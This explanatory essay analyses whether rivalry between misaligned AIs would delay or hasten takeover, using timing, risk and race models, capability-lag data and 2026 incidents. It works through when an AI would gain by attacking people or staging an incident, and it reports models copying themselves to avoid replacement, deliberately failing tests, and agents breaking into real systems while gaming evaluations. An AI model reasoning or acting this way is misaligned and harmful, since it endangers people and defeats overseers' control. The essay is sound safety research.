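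Kokotajlo still believed that the lead needed for domination would shrink as progress sped up. When a commenter asked whether that lead should be measured in ideas rather than time, Kokotajlo thought that might be better. By that measure, faster progress could help the leader. If the whole world produces 100 ideas a year, a 30-year lead is worth 3,000 ideas. A company that made 30 percent of the world's discoveries and kept them all secret would need a century to get that far ahead. If the world produced 10,000 ideas a year, the company would need only one year, and keeping its discoveries secret for that long would be much easier.

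These numbers are invented and don't account for the chance that rivals would make the same discoveries. But they fit what Kokotajlo still thought after his correction. He expected that doing 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would be enough to give a single company a decisive advantage. He also pointed out that the company wouldn't have to win a war against its own government if it could gain control of that government through lobbying and other means.

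### The lag, attack and defence model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turned the question into a comparison of times. They posted their model as a draft and asked for feedback. In its simplest version there are two AIs, and A begins its takeoff before B. The model uses four lengths of time:

- Takeoff time is how long an AI takes to become free of its developers' control and able to plan an attack or a defence. It is the same for both AIs.
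- Lag time is how long after A's takeoff begins B's takeoff begins.
- Attack time is how long A then needs to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disable B.
- Defence time is how long B needs, after its own takeoff, to make itself safe.

Counting from the start of A's takeoff, A's attack comes after the takeoff time plus the attack time. B's defence is ready after the lag time plus the takeoff time plus the defence time. Takeoff time is in both sums, so it cancels out, and A wins if its attack time is shorter than the lag time plus the defence time. Even if the two AIs start together, A wins if its attack time is shorter than B's defence time.

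The model assumes that A always attacks and B always defends as soon as possible. They know which of them is ahead, and they don't make deals. A defence stops no attacks until it is finished, and then it stops them all.

Nobody knows the real times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein gave each one an average and a spread. In one case, B's lag behind A averages 60 units of time, A's attack time averages 6 and B's defence time averages 3. On average, B is ready 57 units too late, which is about 17 standard deviations, so A is almost certain to win. In the other case, the averages are 15, 30 and 3. B is ready 12 units before the attack on average, and A has about a 0.3 percent chance of winning.

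The draft gives no units. The timeline below treats them as days, uses the averages and adds an invented takeoff time of 30 days.

| Day | Lag 60, attack 6, defence 3 | Lag 15, attack 30, defence 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A's takeoff begins | A's takeoff begins |
| 15 | – | B's takeoff begins |
| 30 | A starts planning its attack | A starts planning its attack |
| 36 | A's attack succeeds | – |
| 45 | – | B starts building its defence |
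| 48 | – | B's defence is ready |
| 60 | B's takeoff would have begun | A's attack fails |

In the long-lag case, people have 36 days to act. They may still be able to switch A off during the first 30, but A is out of its developers' control for the last six. In the short-lag case, people have 60 days before the attack. The extra 24 days come from A's slower attack, not from B's presence. B adds only the time after day 60, when A would otherwise have ruled alone.

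The model has only one round, so it doesn't predict how long that period would last. In reality, A could look for a way past B's defence. If it had a 10 percent chance of finding one each year, the stalemate would last ten years on average, or two years if the chance were 50 percent.

Takeoff time doesn't affect which AI wins, but it does affect how long people have before any attack. If each takeoff lasted three years instead of 30 days, A would still win in one case and fail in the other, but people would have about three more years. Slowing down both takeoffs might therefore give people more time than making sure that A has a rival.

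### Which times are plausible

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that A would usually win. In their example, someone expects the lag to last months, attack and defence to take days, and defence to be about twice as fast as attack. That person might assign a 90 percent probability to the lag alone being longer than the attack time, and another 2 percent to cases in which defending takes longer than both. A wins in all of these cases, so its chance of winning is at least 92 percent.

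Research on computer security also suggests that attackers have an advantage when neither side has invested much. If a system has ten weaknesses, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random, there is a 90 percent chance that the defender has not fixed the one the attacker found. But if the defender finds and fixes nearly all of them, the attacker has little left to use. Developers could therefore help B by finding and fixing weaknesses before its takeoff, perhaps with automated tools. That would also make it harder for a misaligned AI to attack people.

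Limiting the AIs' resources could also help. In the draft's example, attack takes 100, defence takes 50 and the lag is 51. The lag and defence together take 101, so A wins by 1. If scarcity makes both attack and defence take 50 percent longer, attack takes 150 but the lag and defence together take 126, so B survives.

Rivalry might protect people for a while when AIs plan slowly, but stop doing so when they plan faster, unless the lag between them shrinks too. Suppose that attack and defence each take half as long as in the short-lag case, while the lag stays at 15 days. A then needs 15 days to attack, and B is ready after 16.5, so A wins.

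### AIs that weigh the risks

In a later version of the model, A decides whether attacking is worthwhile. Suppose A values victory at 100, leaving B alone at 40 and a failed attack at 30, because failure would waste resources and might lose it B's trade. A will attack if it thinks its chance of success is above one in seven, or about 14 percent. If B could retaliate so severely that A valued a failed attack at −60, A would attack only if it thought its chance was above 62.5 percent.

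B's choice is simpler. Without a defence, it risks permanent destruction, so it should usually build one even if it will probably finish too late.

People could extend the delay by making failure worse for the AIs, or by building AIs that care mostly about the near future and so gain little from ruling alone. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also suggest giving AIs less information about how strong their rivals are. This seems to contradict Fearon's view that hidden strength could cause a war, but Fearon was explaining why bargaining fails, and this model excludes bargaining. If AIs could make deals, keeping them ignorant might do more harm than good.

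An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself. For example, one AI might take off 6 days after the other, with each needing 10 days to prepare an attack or 3 days to build a defence. An AI that builds a defence is safe in either position, because, counting from the leader's takeoff, the defence will be ready by day 3 if the AI is ahead and by day 9 if it is behind. If the AI prepares an attack and turns out to be behind, the leader can destroy it on day 10, six days before its own attack is ready.

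More rivals make complete victory harder too. If A has an independent 90 percent chance of disabling each of five rivals, it has only a 59 percent chance of disabling them all. It must also divide its resources among several attacks and guard against attacks from several directions. Most of the benefit of having more rivals would disappear if they all ran software with the same undiscovered weakness.

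*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* is much more pessimistic about having many rivals. It argues that once many AIs can improve themselves, each can hide, build up its abilities and strike, and the first to attack probably wins. The argument is about AIs that obey different people, but it could apply to misaligned AIs too.

Both arguments could be right. Adding AIs makes each one less likely to succeed but increases the number that might try. If two AIs each have a 5 percent chance a year of taking over, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is just under 10 percent. If ten AIs each have a 2 percent chance, it is about 18 percent. In that case, more rivals would shorten the delay. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that more projects would also make it harder for people to agree not to build such AIs and harder to catch the dangerous ones.

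### A stalemate between AIs can leave people exposed

The model does not include people. B's defence protects B, but it would not help people if A responded on day 60 by cutting off a whole region's electricity.

A's first attack might also target people, since A would have a reason to stop any company about to finish a third AI. The model doesn't include a defence time for people, but governments would probably need years to secure all their power stations and laboratories, whereas B needs three days in both examples.

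Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't think their model fits a conflict between AIs and people. People don't have a takeoff, so there is no natural way to measure how far they lag behind. A single intrusion might destroy an AI, but disempowering humanity would be more like a conventional war. These are good reasons not to use the formula to estimate people's chances. A result of 0.3 percent in the model is only the chance that A disables B, and people could suffer a disaster in the other 99.7 percent of cases.

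### The gap between today's leading systems

The gaps between today's models give a rough idea of how far future systems might lag behind one another, although today's models aren't fighting. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single scale of general ability, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, because individual tests usually become too easy within one to three years.

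In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous record, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, five points equal about four months of progress.

The lead didn't last four months. On 17 November, eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. OpenAI must have been close to finishing that model when Anthropic took the lead. A gap in scores therefore shows how much progress separates two released models, but not how long the follower will take to catch up.

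Another way to measure lag is to find when anyone first released a model that scored at least as high as a developer's best model. The lags below are from Epoch's data up to August 2026, and in each case the earlier model came from OpenAI.

| Developer | Model | Release in 2026 | Score | First model to score as high | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March | 4.4 |
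| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 August | 156.4 | GPT-5.4, 5 March | 4.9 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | 157.1 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March | 5.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February | 5.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 12 August | 156.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 August | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February | 6.2 |

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies. Epoch's data don't mark which models are open, but Moonshot and DeepSeek have usually published the weights of their main models. If they did so with these, open models were about four to six months behind in the summer of 2026. The uncertainty in Kimi K3's score alone means its lag could be anywhere from about three to seven months.

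Leads have become shorter. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 held the lead for a record of nearly a year, until Claude 3 Opus narrowly passed it in February 2024. Between September 2024 and June 2026, the lead changed companies five times. No company kept it for much longer than seven months, and Google lost it twice, after 16 and 23 days.

A single score also hides differences that could matter in a conflict. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, two points ahead of Fable 5.1, but put it three points behind on software engineering. (The November newsletter's score for the same model was three points higher, so scores that Epoch published at different times aren't exactly comparable.)

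*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including cybersecurity, chip design and AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra was 17 points behind Fable 5.2 on this work, although the two were about level on the index.

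An AI would need particular abilities to disable a rival, such as finding weaknesses in software and staying hidden. Its lead in these abilities could be much longer or shorter than its lead in general ability. No current index measures how long one AI would take to disable another, so nobody can apply the formula to today's systems with any confidence. Still, if A were four months ahead of B and could attack in less than four months, B's defence wouldn't be ready in time, however quickly B could build it.

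### Faster progress

The rate of 14 points a year may already be out of date. It was only 6 points a year for models built before AIs learned to reason at length, and at that rate a five-point lead would have equaled ten months of progress.

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published in November 2026, gives a reason to think that progress has sped up again. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it does so. Using OpenAI's published figures on predicting its own code, METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. This suggests that a trend fitted to older models could underestimate how fast newer ones are improving, though it doesn't mean that models are improving seven times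 as fast at everything.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded, shortened its forecasts in the same month. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the contributors expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. They relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

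The effect on the lag depends on who speeds up. If all developers moved from 14 points a year to 28, a five-point lead would shrink from about four months to about two. If only A's developer sped up, A's lead would grow to 12 points after six months and 19 after a year. B, still improving at 14 points a year, would then need about 16 months to reach the level A had already reached.

METR's calculation and the AI Futures Project's main evidence each concern a single developer, so neither can settle which of these is happening. The tie between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that at least two companies have kept pace with each other so far. IAPS expects a takeoff lasting months or years would probably give a rival country time to notice and respond, although an unexpected breakthrough could catch it unprepared.

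### Leads that outsiders can't see

Every lag in the table depends on when companies chose to release their models. One company might release its models a month after finishing them, while another waits six months. If their newest public models are equally good, the second company may be five months ahead.

Companies already have models that the public can't use. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open for 18 years. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5.2, it reserved Mythos, a version without the same safeguards, for vetted groups.

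Public releases also help competitors keep up, because competitors can test a released model, learn what is possible and train their own models on its answers. In his 2019 essay, Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" at some point, keeping their discoveries to themselves while living on money from investors or governments. Their rivals would then lose this help just as the leaders' research was speeding up.

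The lag between the leading AI and its follower could change most after the crossover, the point at which AIs do most of the work of improving themselves. In Bostrom's example, two AIs that start two months apart both pass the crossover before either reaches strong superintelligence. If they start four months apart, the leader reaches strong superintelligence a month before the follower reaches the crossover. The errors in Epoch's scores would make it hard to tell a two-month lag from a four-month one, even for public models. A company could also have an AI past the crossover while its newest public model was still months short of it.

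## Whether competition would make an AI attack too early

An AI that expects a rival to overtake it has less reason to wait. It might attempt a takeover too early, when it is still likely to fail, because its chances would be even worse later. If the attempt failed, people would learn of the danger from an AI they could still beat. This resembles Powell's account of a declining state that attacks while it still has a lead, except that the AI attacks people instead of the rival it fears.

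### A race between strength and rivals

The sceptic who compared rival AIs to crabs in a bucket built a simple model of this in 2022. An AI has some chance of defeating people, which grows as it gathers knowledge and resources. If it succeeds, it still has to beat every other AI that wants the world. If all of them are equally likely to win that war, the AI's overall chance is its chance of defeating people divided by the number of contenders, including itself. A newcomer can count as more or less than one contender if it is stronger or weaker than the older AIs, which gives an effective number of contenders.

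Suppose an AI starts with no rivals and a 1 percent chance of defeating people. In the first case, its chance doubles every year until it reaches 100 percent, while the effective number of contenders grows 1.5-fold a year. The second case swaps the two rates.

| Year | Chance of defeating people, first case | Contenders, first case | Overall chance, first case | Overall chance, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
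| 0 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 1.5 | 1.3% | 0.75% |
| 2 | 4% | 2.3 | 1.8% | 0.56% |
| 4 | 16% | 5.1 | 3.2% | 0.32% |
| 6 | 64% | 11.4 | 5.6% | 0.18% |
| 7 | 100% | 17.1 | 5.9% | 0.13% |
| 8 | 100% | 25.6 | 3.9% | 0.10% |

In the first case, the AI's overall chance rises by a third each year and peaks at just under 7 percent late in the seventh year, when it becomes certain to defeat people. After that, new rivals would only lower its chance, so it waits until the peak and then attacks. In the second case, its overall chance falls by a quarter each year, so it does best to attack at once.

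An AI's starting chance of success doesn't affect this choice. Even an AI with a one-in-a-million chance should attack immediately if its rivals are multiplying faster than its own strength is growing. The weakest AIs would therefore be the most reckless, provided they knew they were improving slowly, while a stronger AI could wait.

Competition protects people only in the second case, where the AI attacks while people have a 99 percent chance of beating it. In the first case, rivals cut the AI's overall chance of winning from 100 percent to about 7 percent, but people lose whichever AI wins.

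Rivals might still lead a fast-growing AI to attack a little earlier. Suppose that by year 3 it could have a cruder plan with a 50 percent chance of defeating people. There would be only about 3.4 contenders by then, so its overall chance of success would be about 15 percent, more than twice its chance if it waited until it was sure to defeat people. It would choose the cruder plan, and people would have a 50 percent chance of surviving the attack.

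Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. The sceptic expects the number of AIs to grow faster than any one AI's chance of success, because taking over the world is very hard and early AIs will be full of flaws. He or she admits that this is probably a minority view among people who worry about AI. The number of contenders would grow slowly if only a few companies could afford to build such systems, and later rivals would make no difference if the first system could overpower everyone within months.

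One commenter doubted that a premature attack would make much difference. An AI with a 10 percent chance of success might attack because stronger AIs would soon stop it. If those stronger AIs are misaligned, people are about to lose anyway unless they act extremely quickly. If they are aligned, people hardly need the warning. This argument assumes that the stronger AIs will arrive whatever people do. But developers might not have finished them yet, and an attack could persuade people to stop the work.

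### When a model expects its developer to replace it

An AI's most urgent rival may be the next version of itself. Suppose a company retrains an AI that wants as many blue paperclips as possible, and the retraining happens to make it want red ones instead. To the first version, the new one is an enemy with better abilities and the company's support. A version still in training is most at risk, because its developer will almost certainly change it.

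Another forum writer suggested that such an AI would compare how fast its goal was likely to change with how fast its chance of success was growing. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance of taking over if it attacks now, and its goal has an 80 percent chance of surviving the next round of training. If the training would raise its chance of taking over to 2 percent, waiting gives it a 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 percent chance of taking over with its current goal, so it waits. If the training would raise its chance only to 1.2 percent, that figure falls to 0.96 percent, and it does better to attack now.

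A variation on Saklakov's model shows how much a fixed retirement date could matter. The AI earns a reward of 1 at each step, values each step at 99 percent of the one before, and has a 1 percent chance of being shut down at each step. Staying obedient is worth about 50 to it, and a successful takeover is worth 99 minus whatever the AI loses by taking over. Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that the risk of shutdown never changes, so the AI gains nothing by waiting and either attacks immediately or never does.

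Now suppose that the AI loses nothing in a successful takeover, but that people shut it down if the takeover fails. The AI would need about a 51 percent chance of success for an attack to be worthwhile. But if it knew that people would shut it down after the current step, obeying would be worth only 1, and a chance of just over 1 percent would be enough.

This pressure exists only if the AI expects its successor to have different goals. Redwood Research thinks many early misaligned AIs would expect that. An AI that cares about its own welfare gains nothing when a different AI takes over, and two AIs with randomly drawn goals are unlikely to want the same thing. An AI might also be unsure what it would want after more reflection, and so unable to tell whether its successor would agree. Changing the training data between versions would make early AIs more open to deals with people, but it would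 also give them more reason to attack before they were ready.

The pressure to attack early would be weaker if an AI could keep its goal through training. An AI that understood the training process might behave however its trainers wanted, so that its real goal no longer affected its score. Training would then not select for or against the goal, which could still drift by accident. If the AI learned to prevent this drift before it could plausibly attempt a takeover, it could wait without its goal drifting.

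### How current models react to being replaced

Researchers have tested whether current models resist replacement, but not whether the prospect of replacement would lead them to attempt a takeover. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes an older test in which OpenAI's o1 had a strong goal and found messages about its coming replacement. The model tried to copy itself and interfere with the replacement in about 2 percent of runs.

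*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) judges the evidence for self-preservation to be positive but weak. One of the two studies it reviews left models no way to preserve their goals except by doing harm, so the models may only have been solving the problem they were given. Neither study tested subtler strategies, such as hiding abilities.

*SurvAIval* (2026) did test something similar. Agents took a short knowledge test, and in some runs an agent that scored high would be replaced and its weights deleted. Agents deliberately answered wrongly in 24 percent of those runs, compared with 5 percent when the score had no such consequence.

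The same study found that agents often had other reasons for resisting removal. When they resisted, they mentioned their own fate in 37 percent of cases, the task in 30 percent and other people in 19 percent. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself resisted in 10 percent of runs, but in 54 percent when its memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents were at least as likely to resist a cost cut that would remove an ordinary tool as one that would remove them.

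The knowledge test suggests that the threat of replacement can change what a model does, but deliberately failing a test is a way to hide rather than attack. An AI that could delay its replacement this way would have less need to risk a takeover attempt, so people would be less likely to see a premature one.

### Slowing the rivals or joining them

An AI whose rivals are multiplying too fast could try to slow them down by sabotaging AI companies or making people more afraid of AI. In another of the sceptic's cases, an AI gets a competitor to carry out a failed attack that kills hundreds or thousands of people. Governments then restrict new AIs but keep existing ones that seem safe, including the AI that instigated the attack.

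Suppose the AI from the second case stages this incident in year 3. The crackdown halves its chance of defeating people, but the number of contenders now grows by 20 percent a year instead of doubling. The AI's overall chance drops to about 0.2 percent, returns to 1 percent around year 10 and reaches 2 percent around year 13, twice what it could have had by attacking at the start. If the incident came in year 6 instead, its overall chance would never return to 1 percent, even if the crackdown didn't weaken the AI.

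So an attack that looked like a desperate mistake by one AI might be part of another AI's long-term plan. People would learn from the attack that AIs can be dangerous, but they might trust the wrong ones afterwards.

The AIs could also form a coalition. If sharing knowledge made each member's chance of defeating people grow 2.5-fold a year instead of 1.5-fold, that chance would grow faster than the number of contenders, even if that number doubled every year. Each member's overall chance would then rise from 1 percent to about 3 percent over five years. The members would wait until they were sure to defeat people, and they could destroy any AI that refused to join.

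The sceptic thinks an alliance between AIs would probably be the worst case for people, since several AIs working together would make fewer mistakes than one. An alliance would also prevent the early failures that competition might cause. But the sceptic doubts that AIs planning to destroy each other would stay allied for long.

### Whether an early AI would take the gamble

These cases all involve AIs with lasting goals they can satisfy only by controlling the world. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes systems that might want something much narrower. An AI that cared only about the reward for its current actions would gain nothing from ruling the world after its task ended, and different copies of it would have no goal in common. It might cheat or break into a computer to get a better score, but the prospect of being replaced would give it no reason to attempt a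 takeover. Redwood Research considers such systems more likely than AIs that scheme for long-term control, but thinks that wildly superhuman ones could still cause people to lose control.

Even an AI with a lasting goal might prefer a small, safe payment to a slim chance of gaining everything. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value each additional dollar less than the last. In its main example, an AI values w dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01w), so no amount of money is worth more than 1 to it. Suppose this AI has a 50 percent chance of taking over and believes there is a 51 percent chance that people will keep a promise to pay it. An offer of about $394 is then enough to stop it from rebelling.

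By the same formula, an AI with only a 1 percent chance of taking over would settle for about $2, whereas one that valued resources in proportion to their quantity would want about 2 percent of everything. Whether an AI with poor odds attacks may therefore depend more on its attitude to risk than on how many rivals it has. Forethought acknowledges that current training methods are imprecise, but thinks even a rough tendency to prefer safe payments would help.

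An AI could also consider attacking early and decide against it. In Redwood Research's fictional scenario, the early schemer finds several security holes in its data centre but no way to use them to gain lasting control, so people see no premature attempt before its successor takes over.

Real systems may be less careful. An early AI might be good at hacking but bad at judging its own chances, and the first AIs to attack would tend to be those that overestimated their chances the most. Suppose 100 AIs each have a 5 percent chance of success, but their estimates range from almost nothing to 60 percent. If only those that put their chances above 50 percent attack, every attacker has overestimated its chances more than tenfold. Such mistakes would produce early failures even without competition.

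But AIs might learn to deceive people and to judge their own strength before they become able to take over. They would then hold back until an attempt was likely to work, so the first attempt people saw could be the one that succeeded. *Will there be warning shots?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025) similarly concludes that "superintelligences don't give warning shots". Any earlier disaster would almost certainly come from a much weaker AI, and people might conclude that only weak or badly controlled AIs were dangerous.

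The two views are compatible. A few overconfident AIs could attack and fail in public while one that judged its own strength more accurately waited. People could then learn very little from the absence of further attacks, because the remaining AIs could be either safe or waiting for a better opportunity.

### What a failed attempt would cost

Even a 1 percent chance of takeover adds up if many AIs try. If 100 AIs each made an independent attempt with a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63 percent. If people learned enough from each failure to halve the next AI's chance, the total would never exceed about 2 percent, however many tried. A series of premature attempts would therefore help people only if they noticed the attempts and fixed the weaknesses they exposed. Other AIs could also learn from the failures.

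An AI can also do great damage without taking over. To gain lasting control, it would have to defeat governments and armies and hold off its rivals, whereas it might cause a long blackout with a single intrusion. An AI with a 1 percent chance of taking control could have a much better chance of causing a blackout. The sceptic, who finds the prospect of early attacks fairly reassuring, accepts that they could kill an enormous number of people even if humanity survived them all.

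*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that experts also disagree about whether people would notice misaligned AI before it was in control. It warns that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments and companies complacent. A clumsy attack on a power grid would be hard to miss, but an attempt to gain and keep access to a few computers might look like an ordinary break-in or a software fault, especially if the AI gave up early.

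### The agents that left their test environments in 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 acted without human direction, and people eventually stopped them. Whether this was an early example of a premature attempt depends on what the agents were trying to achieve.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names cheating on a test as a main cause of the incident. The agents were taking a very difficult hacking test and rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. Many agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed the scoring system would reject how they had got it, so they carried on for days without improving their scores. METR's *Brief independent investigation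 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored.

Some of the behaviour was closer to seeking power. OpenAI found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. The same run of cheating also affected tests unrelated to hacking. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies what AI agents can do and what motivates them, thought this suggested a deeper cause.

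Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had also broken into real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up error gave them access to the internet. Its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), found no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. The company thought the models had attacked real targets largely because they believed the targets were part of the exercise.

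In a fuller assessment, Anthropic (2026) partly withdrew that explanation. It thought its models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been reckless in trying to finish the task. When researchers replayed part of the worst incident with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. But Anthropic still found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight.

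By the companies' accounts, the incidents weren't premature attempts at takeover. Neither company reported an agent that wanted lasting control or acted early because it feared a rival or a successor. The agents behaved more like Redwood Research's reward-seekers, which would do a great deal to pass a test and might have no plans beyond it. Developers have an interest in finding a narrow motive, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal its motives. METR's investigation, however, supports OpenAI's account of the motive, and METR has agreed to investigate the incidents at Anthropic.

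The incidents are better evidence about whether people would notice an early attempt. An OpenAI team saw some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but the company didn't recognise what it meant until July. Anthropic discovered a January incident only in August, and the first two affected companies it reached hadn't detected the intrusions. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the cases at different developers had different causes but "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". If people can overlook agents that make little effort to hide, they could easily overlook a takeover attempt that an AI abandons at the first sign of trouble.

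Before the Hugging Face incident, METR (2026) reported that agents often deceived people or exceeded their instructions to complete hard tasks. It knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start running on their own on a small scale, without people's knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made such an operation very hard to shut down. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

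## Whether people would gain time and use it

People have two periods in which to prevent a takeover. The first lasts until AI systems become visibly dangerous, and the second lasts from then until one system dominates. A stalemate between AIs could lengthen the second period, but the most likely cause of a stalemate is a close race between developers, which shortens the first period by making dangerous systems arrive sooner.

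In an invented example, a single careful developer's AI becomes visibly dangerous in month 36 and dominates in month 42, so people have six months to deal with the danger. In a race, dangerous systems arrive nine months earlier, in month 27, but they hold each other back for a while, which delays domination by six months, to month 39. People then have twelve months to deal with a danger they can see, though one system dominates three months earlier than it would have without the race.

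This trade is worth making if a month inside the window is worth more than one and a half months before it. That is plausible if governments do little until they see the danger, or if researchers learn most from systems that have already misbehaved. The value of the trade also depends on how long people need to respond. If they need ten months, only the longer window is long enough. If they need four, the shorter window would have been enough, and they might have used the nine lost months to prepare. If they need 20, both windows are too short.

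Racing could also shorten the stalemate. If everything happens a third faster, dangerous systems arrive in month 27 instead of month 36, and the stalemate lasts nine months instead of 12. A response that takes ten months would then come too late, though it would have fit in the longer stalemate.

### Getting ahead by skipping precautions

A race can reduce safety as well as the time people have. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams that can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a random skill between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

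Unlike a single developer, teams also care who wins. In the model, enmity (e) measures how much a team minds a rival's success. It is 0 if the team doesn't mind at all and 1 if it minds as much as it would a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's skill, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/µ, and winning instead of losing raises its expected payoff by s × e. But it also makes a disaster more likely if it wins, which lowers its expected payoff by x/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en), so teams take fewer precautions when there are more of them or more enmity between them, unless µ is large enough for everyone to choose full safety.

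The table shows the chance of disaster when e is 1 and µ is 2. With these values, skill can put a team ahead by up to twice as much as dropping every precaution would.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge increases the danger because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is just behind it, has a reason to gamble. Extra teams usually increase it too, except when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case, if e is 0.5 and µ is 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2 percent to about 0.5 percent, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom beats four others.

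These results depend on precautions slowing a developer down, and there is some evidence that they do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it monitors. A competitor that skipped this monitoring could use that computing power for research.

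The model also assumes that the first AI determines the whole outcome, which rules out a stalemate between AIs. It can therefore show the harm a race would do, but not whether gaining more time would justify that harm.

### When competitors would stop

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that too, but thought it would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) built a model to study why such a pause is difficult.

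Two firms improve their technology at the same speed until each stops for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. There is also a growing risk of a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits. This risk depends only on how advanced the leading firm's technology is, and it ends once both firms stop improving their technology.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends. A firm that stops at the right moment knows that its rival, now alone, will prefer to stop too. But this may happen very late, because the race can continue until the rate of disaster exceeds the rate at which further development raises a firm's profits. If development raises profits by 30 percent a year, the firms might not stop until the chance of a disaster within a year was about one in four. They consider only the profits they would lose and ignore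 the harm to anyone else.

If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. In one numerical example, disaster comes after one unit of time on average if the firms never stop. Racing forever becomes a possible equilibrium only if a firm takes more than 15 units to learn that the other has stopped. So if the firms trust each other to act rationally, even poor monitoring could be enough to keep them from racing forever.

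Distrust makes the problem much harder. Fudenberg and Koh next let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop. In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is reasonable. If news about the rival takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, two reasonable firms can still stop together, because waiting to check on each other is too dangerous. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, waiting becomes attractive, so neither stops. If it takes less than about 0.6 units, a firm can risk stopping first. A small improvement in monitoring can therefore keep both firms from stopping, even though a large one would help them stop.

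This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous. Teams in their model learn how strong their rivals are, which tells them when to gamble, whereas firms in the newer model learn whether a rival has stopped and so when they can stop too. An agreement might therefore work best if inspectors could confirm a halt without revealing how far each company had got.

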